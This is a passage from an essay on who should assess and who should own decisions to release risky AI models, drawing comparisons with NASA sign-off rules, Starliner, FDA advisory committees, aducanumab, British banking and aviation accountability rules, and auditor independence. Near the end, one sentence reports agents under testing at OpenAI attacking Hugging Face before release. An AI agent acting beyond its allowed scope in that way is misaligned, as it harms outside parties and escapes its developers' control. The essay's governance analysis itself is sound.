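Outsiders also need to know why a decision-maker overrode the evaluators, because an override can be right. Evaluators make mistakes, and some are too cautious. Outsiders can check a reason such as "I went ahead because the high estimate depends on a test we have since found to be faulty." OpenAI's framework doesn't require leadership to record why it rejected advice. At Anthropic, the two executives who decide also approve the assessment, so the final version may contain no disagreement for them to explain.

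A chief executive should have to write down why the risk is worth taking even when she agrees with her advisers. If she had to give reasons only when she rejected their advice, she could avoid explaining herself by always following it, and the advisers would in effect be making the decisions without answering for them.

Someone must also be able to do something about a bad decision. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, the threat of punishment halved the share of groups that ended with the unfair split, from 80% to 39%, even though many players handed over the choice because of it. But recipients punished according to the result. If A handed over the choice and B chose the fair split, they took only 0.24 points from A.

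Punishing bad results works poorly when the result is a rare catastrophe. An executive who accepts a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year for ten years has about a 99% chance of seeing no catastrophe, and will probably retire with a reputation for good judgment. If a catastrophe does happen, dismissing her or fining the company will do little to make up for it. Executives therefore have to face consequences for badly reasoned decisions, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Directors could reverse the release or withhold her bonus, or a regulator could suspend the release. OpenAI's board committee has the right kind of power because it can halt a release, but outsiders can't see enough of its work to know when it should have done so and didn't.

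### People who had no part in the decision

Suppose the invented company publishes the assessment, its chief executive gives her reasons, and its board is willing to dismiss her. The decision now has an owner, but she answers to directors elected by the company's shareholders, not by the people the model might kill.

In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, the people who would lose from an unfair split could punish it. When they couldn't, two thirds of the players in A's position took the larger share themselves, so it was clear who had made the decision. A chief executive who has nothing to fear from the people she endangers might decide just as openly.

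People near a risky factory have a little more say when a public agency, rather than a company, makes the decision. William Ruckelshaus alone decided about the smelter in Tacoma, but he served a president whom the residents could vote against. An AI developer can choose whether to consult the public. Californians have some indirect influence through the legislators who wrote the state's AI law, but people in Lagos or Jakarta don't have even that, though an AI catastrophe could kill them too.

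Companies often impose risks on people without asking their permission, as airlines do on those who live under flight paths. But airlines work within safety limits that public authorities set, whereas AI developers still largely choose for themselves how much catastrophic risk to accept. Naming the executive who accepts that risk lets others know whom to blame, but it doesn't mean they have consented to the risk.

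## Which arrangements protect the assessors and also name an owner?

No single arrangement does both well, but some combinations might. A developer could let its assessors refuse to sign a misleading summary, make one executive publish her reasons for accepting the risk, and have somebody else choose the outside reviewers. NASA, drug regulators, banks and airlines have tried versions of these ideas, with mixed results.

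### Who has to agree at NASA

The Columbia investigators wanted engineers outside the shuttle programme to control its technical requirements. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explain that the agency applied the idea to all its space flight programmes. NASA appoints technical authorities in engineering, safety and medicine, who check a project's decisions from outside its chain of command.

Their powers come from NPR 7120.5, NASA's rules for managing space flight projects, the text of which is in the interim directive *NID 7120 148*. If engineers can't rule out that a valve on a crewed spacecraft will stick, the responsible technical authorities must formally concur, on the technical merits, before the spacecraft flies. The safety organisation must agree that the risk is acceptable. The astronauts or their official spokesperson must consent, and so must the astronauts' supervisors. Finally,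 the programme, project or operations manager must formally accept the risk.

On paper, this arrangement leaves one owner, because the manager stays "ultimately responsible" for the project's safety no matter how many others agree. But it doesn't fully separate assessment from decision, because a safety office that judges a risk acceptable is doing what the 1983 committee called risk management.

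NASA must fund technical authorities so that projects can't use the funding to influence them, as the shuttle programme could before the Columbia accident. Managers at the authorities' own NASA centres sign their performance reviews. One gap is that a project manager must agree to the appointment of the chief engineer who will check the project, so he can help keep out someone he expects to be difficult.

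At NASA, if a technical authority and a manager can't agree on something important, either can raise a formal dissent. When there is time, they write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. They send this to the next level of management and notify the level above that. An unresolved dispute keeps moving up, if necessary to the Administrator, and the dissenter gets each decision in writing. On the night before the Challenger launch, objections stopped with one manager. Under this procedure, an engineer could have sent them to higher management.

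Under an awkward exception to the procedure, a manager who thinks it best for the project may "proceed at risk" while the dispute continues, as long as the next level up knows. That is reasonable for a design that engineers can change later, but a launch can't be undone. NASA wants people to resolve disputes before proceeding whenever possible, and it requires concurrence on residual risk, but the text doesn't specify which rule takes precedence when time runs short.

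### Starliner

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the International Space Station on a test flight planned to last eight days. Five thrusters failed as it approached, and for a while it could not move forward to dock. NASA eventually sent the capsule home empty, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX craft the following March.

Thrusters had also failed on both earlier flights, which carried no crew. According to the investigation NASA released in February 2026, described in The Space Review's *We failed them*, the agency had accepted the thruster risk "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". NASA had formally accepted the risk, but it understood the risk poorly. Some of the people the investigators interviewed felt that they had to prove the capsule unsafe, as the shuttle engineers had. One compared arguing against the prevailing view to "pushing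 a rock uphill". The schedule probably made this harder. For 41 of the 60 months before the flight, a planned launch was less than six months away.

It was also unclear who owned the risk. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises the agency and Congress, criticised NASA for not declaring a mishap during the flight. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* quotes the panel as calling this "a diffusion of safety accountability" and reports that it left staff confused about who had authority to decide. The panel partly blamed contracts that treated an unproven spacecraft as a service NASA was buying. Even specialists can find it hard to judge such a process from outside. The panel's previous annual report had commended NASA's handling of the same flight, according to Tribou's *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner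 issue*.

The people who doubted Starliner won the most important argument, and the capsule returned without its astronauts. On the way down it lost another thruster, which left one of its controls without a backup. It is hard to know how much the sign-off rule contributed to the decision to keep the astronauts off. After the investigation, NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman promised "leadership accountability" but gave few details.

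### A veto or second signature for AI assessors

Under a rule like NASA's, OpenAI's leadership could not release a model over the Safety Advisory Group's objection. The two sides would write down their disagreement and take it to the board's safety committee. The evaluators' budget would come from outside the product organisation. At Anthropic, the second signature would have to come from someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer, who already shares in the decision.

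NASA's requirement for consent is harder to copy. NASA can ask two astronauts whether they accept a risk, but an AI company can't ask everyone a catastrophe might kill. A government is the nearest thing those people have to an official spokesperson.

The main objection to giving assessors a veto is that it makes them too cautious. An evaluator who approves a model that later helps kill thousands of people will be publicly blamed, but if she blocks a model that would have sped up a cure, the patients will probably never find out. This gives her a personal reason to refuse, even when she thinks the benefits outweigh the risks.

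People who hold a veto can also come under pressure not to use it. In September 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for several safety violations. In one of them, the agency alleged, an employee pressed a colleague who approves aircraft on the FAA's behalf to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could keep to its delivery schedule. The colleague had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Because the colleague's signature had legal force, pressing for it was an offence that a regulator could punish. Nobody outside an AI company can punish an executive for pressing an evaluator in this way.

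Some of this would be avoided if the evaluators certified only that they had run the tests they thought necessary and that the summary given to the chief executive was faithful to their findings, not that the risk was worth taking. At the invented company from earlier sections, they would have refused to sign the two-page summary that left out the 1 in 1,000 figure. The chief executive could still have released the model, but she could not have claimed afterwards that nobody had warned her.

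A full veto makes more sense where a mistake is permanent. A company can restrict a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. GovAI suggests a middle option, in which the company promises to get board approval for any deployment above a certain level of capability. That wouldn't give the assessors a veto, but it would involve people who don't run the launch in the decision.

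Either kind of signature needs a deadline for resolving disputes, because otherwise the assessors can use delay as a bargaining tool. If the evaluators refuse to sign, for example, the board might have a week to hear both sides and decide.

### Advisers who vote in public

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug. Before deciding, it can consult an advisory committee of outside experts, who sit with representatives of patients and industry. The law requires open meetings, and most end in a vote. Members may vote on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, so they often go well beyond risk assessment. The FDA doesn't have to follow their advice.

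*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) found that when the FDA disagreed with its advisory committees over meetings held from 2008 to 2015, the agency was usually more cautious. The study covered 376 meetings, according to STAT News' *The FDA disagrees with its own expert panels how often?* (2019). The agency disagreed with its advisers 22% of the time, and in three quarters of those cases it took the more restrictive course.

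Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, seem to have found the opposite. They studied 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 and concluded that the FDA was more likely than its advisers to favour approval. Their result differs mostly because of how long they waited, as their figures for new drugs show.

| Disagreement over a new drug | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
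|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, FDA had not approved | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Committee against, FDA had approved | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

After a year, the FDA had been the stricter party in 22 of the 30 disagreements, or 73%, which is close to the earlier study's three quarters. Many of the drugs that committees had opposed later reached the market, but companies had sometimes submitted new evidence, so an approval five years after a vote doesn't necessarily mean that the FDA overruled the committee. The median wait for approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one.

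The FDA's actions matched 88% of the votes that Daval and colleagues could compare. The advisers' influence may explain this, but Daval and colleagues offer two other explanations. The advisers may be good at predicting what the FDA was going to do anyway, or the FDA may organise the meetings to favour the answer it wants. Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds* reports that the agency was less likely to overrule a united committee. This is somewhat better evidence of influence, although in an easy case the advisers would also agree with each other and with the FDA.

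The bigger weakness is that the FDA decides whether to ask its advisers at all. It held 50 of these meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. It also rarely reconvened a committee that had voted no. In 2021 its vaccine advisers declined to endorse a third dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for the general population, and a few months later the agency authorised one without consulting them again. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, interprets this pattern as a way to avoid scrutiny before a controversial reversal.

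The agency's leaders have since questioned whether they need the votes at all. In September 2025 *KFF Health News* reported that George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's chief drug regulator, wanted to move away from panel votes on individual drugs. He left the agency that November. Two months before his remarks, the FDA had published more than 200 letters rejecting applications, so it was sharing more of its own reasoning while asking for outsiders' reasoning less often.

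### Aducanumab

Biogen ended two large trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab early because they seemed to be failing, but a later analysis suggested that the drug had worked in one of them. In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug was effective. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 on different grounds. The drug reduced deposits of a protein called amyloid in the brain, and the agency judged this reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The agency had not asked the committee to vote on that argument. Three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study of votes with Daval. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* attributes part of the outrage to the agency's disagreement with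 its advisers, since such disagreement was already uncommon.

The decision did have an owner. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the FDA's drug centre, defended it in public, and the agency released internal memos explaining its reasons. Anyone could compare these with the committee's discussion. The publicity didn't stop the approval, but other institutions could reach their own conclusions. Medicare, which insures most older Americans, largely limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

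### Publishing the reasons for an override

An AI developer could promise to publish its advisers' recommendation with each major release, along with the decision-maker's reasons if she rejected it. OpenAI has no such rule. Adopting one would take little time, because an executive who overrides her advisers ought to have reasons already.

The FDA's experience suggests the main objection, that a decision-maker who dreads publishing an override can stop asking for advice. She might also ask a narrower question, as the FDA did when it left amyloid out of the vote, or her advisers might soften their recommendation so there is nothing to override.

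*FDA's adcomm process needs reform, researchers say* (Schneider, 2022) describes proposals that would help with the first two problems. Three Harvard researchers wanted the FDA to state when it would convene a committee, publish its questions in advance and standardise some of them. A developer could likewise require a recommendation from its advisers for every model that reaches a capability threshold, and always ask them whether the safeguards are adequate, which tests are missing and what more limited release they considered.

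Softened advice is harder to prevent. Publishing each adviser's view separately would help, because a consensus can hide a lone dissent. Advisers should also be able to give a range or a condition. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* notes a concern that yes-or-no votes may not capture members' uncertainty, and uncertainty is often the most important thing an AI assessor has to report.

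### One name on the decision

After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had dodged blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out what that manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager in charge of that area, but they have to show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the manager but dropped this before the regime began.

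Regulators have rarely used these powers, and in the first seven years they publicly fined only two senior bank managers under the regime's conduct rules. Both cases concerned how decision-makers dealt with people who raise or assess risks. In 2018 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, paid £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a new recruit. In 2023 Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, paid £81,620 over a computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts. He had not obtained enough assurance that the company running the new system was ready, and the experts' clearance of the migration did not excuse him.

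Two fines can't show whether the regime works, since so few could mean either that it deters misconduct or that it fails to catch it. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the regulator was asking firms it supervises about its own rules. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed changes intended to halve the regime's administrative burden.

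American aviation rules take a simpler approach. Each airline must identify an "accountable executive", who has final authority over its operations, controls the money and staff those operations need, and is ultimately responsible for safety. The company must also specify which levels of management may accept a safety risk. In 2024 the FAA extended the rules to charter operators and aircraft manufacturers. The rules have no equivalent of the British duty to take reasonable steps, and penalties normally fall on the company.

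Naming an executive doesn't guarantee that warnings will reach her. In February 2024, a panel of experts that Congress had ordered the FAA to convene reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and other employees over safety culture. Boeing already had a voluntary safety management system at the time.

British military aviation rules go further and specify how the named person must decide. Under the UK government's *RA1210 Issue 9*, a duty holder must first reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable, giving safety more weight when the risk is larger. The duty holder then weighs the residual risk against the expected benefit. Most frontier safety frameworks lack a risk-benefit decision assigned to a named person.

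The aviation rule would be the easiest for AI developers to adopt. OpenAI's chief executive can delegate decisions to accept risk, but a delegate would qualify as an accountable executive only if they controlled the budget and staff. Anthropic would have to say which of its two decision-makers prevails. The British regime would need a law and a regulator, but it has a big advantage for rare catastrophes because the regulator can act when an executive skips a required step, even if nobody has been hurt.

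An executive named as the owner may collect paperwork to prove she took reasonable steps. She may also press her assessors to word their report reassuringly, because it is now her legal defence. Naming an owner therefore makes it more important to protect the assessors.

### Reviewers the company can't choose alone

Outside reviewers depend less on a company if it can't pick them. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a two-year experiment on 473 of these factories. About half the factories had auditors who were assigned at random, were paid from a central fund and knew that other engineers would repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely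 that a factory met the legal limit. The factories they audited also cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show that the choice of auditor mattered most. Also, nobody can directly measure the chance of an AI catastrophe the way an engineer can remeasure the smoke from a chimney. But the result is a strong reason to doubt auditors whom a company both selects and pays.

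Anthropic has taken a step toward protecting assessors by requiring the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve its reviewers. Anthropic also looks for reviewers with an incentive to be candid, and its policy warns against teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. The protection would be stronger if developers paid into a common fund and a public body assigned the reviewers. Illinois could try this when its audits begin. The body could also require reviewers to start during training, since METR's reviews of Anthropic came too late to affect the company's decisions.

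The usual objection is that there aren't enough qualified people. Anthropic writes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers, used to, or hope to, and a rule that excluded them all might leave nobody. GovAI replies that Anthropic could help create reviewers by committing in advance to work with them, so that a new organisation could hire staff knowing it would have something to review. That will take a few years, and until then a strict rule might produce thorough reviews of a few models or shallow reviews of all of them.

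### A public authority that decides

Governments could also take the final decision away from developers, as they do with drugs. A company would submit its assessment, a regulator's staff would check it, and nobody could deploy the model until a public official approved it. That official would own the decision and answer to an elected government and the courts, which no arrangement inside a company can achieve. Anthropic favours a version of this system, with third parties judging developers' safety arguments.

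Delay is the main objection. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application, or six for priority drugs. The leading AI developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a model could be out of date by the time it was approved. Approving whole categories of similar models would help, and Anthropic suggests that a single analysis could cover many releases. The law would also have to specify whether a model is approved or refused when the authority misses its deadline. If the authority is overworked, automatic approval will let dangerous models through and automatic refusal will hold back harmless ones.

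Companies could capture the authority too. Drug companies' fees pay for a large share of the FDA's work on medicines, and an AI regulator would probably have to recruit from the companies it regulates. Politicians can also interfere, as they did at the EPA under Anne Gorsuch. A licence to release a model would not prevent accidents before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was still testing. To prevent those, the authority would need a say in training and internal use, which would require more staff and cause more delay.

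### Scoring the designs

The scores run from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). Independence means how well assessors are protected from people who want to launch, ownership means how clear it is who must answer for accepting the risk, and speed means how little the design would delay a release. The scores are judgments and shouldn't be added up, because speed doesn't make up for the lack of an owner.

| Design | Independence | Ownership | Speed |
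|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's sign-off rule | 2: separate funding and a right of appeal, but the manager has a say in who checks the project | 2: a manager formally accepts the risk, but Starliner staff were confused about who owned it | 2: authorities follow the work daily, but a dispute can go all the way to the top |
| FDA advisory committees | 2: outsiders vote in public, but the agency decides when to ask and what | 3: the votes don't bind the agency, so the decision is plainly its own | 2: meetings take long preparation, but the agency can skip them |
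| Senior Managers Regime | 1: it can punish an executive who hunts for a critic, but gives assessors no power of their own | 3: it names the person beforehand and allows fines, though they are rare | 3: regulators approve people, not each product |
| Aviation's accountable executive and duty holder | 1: the assessors still work under the person who decides | 3: the named person has the authority to act, although US penalties usually fall on the company | 3: no outside approval of each decision |
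| Full veto for AI assessors | 2: nobody can ignore them, so everybody will press them | 1: both sides must agree, so each can blame the other | 1: either side can block a release |
| Assessors' signature on the summary only | 2: they can stop a misleading summary, but may face pressure to sign | 3: the executive alone accepts the risk, knowing what they found | 2: a refusal delays the release until the board's deadline |
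| Published reasons for overrides | 2: executives can't bury advice, but advisers may soften it | 3: the person who overrides must explain why | 3: the reasons should already exist |
| Reviewers the company can't choose alone | 3: the company neither picks nor directly pays them | 1: they assess the risk, but don't settle who accepts it | 2: they can start during training, but there are too few of them |
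| Public authority that decides | 2: the developer can't dismiss its staff, but industry and politicians can influence them | 3: an official must approve, and answers to the government and courts | 1: reviews could take longer than the gap between rival models |
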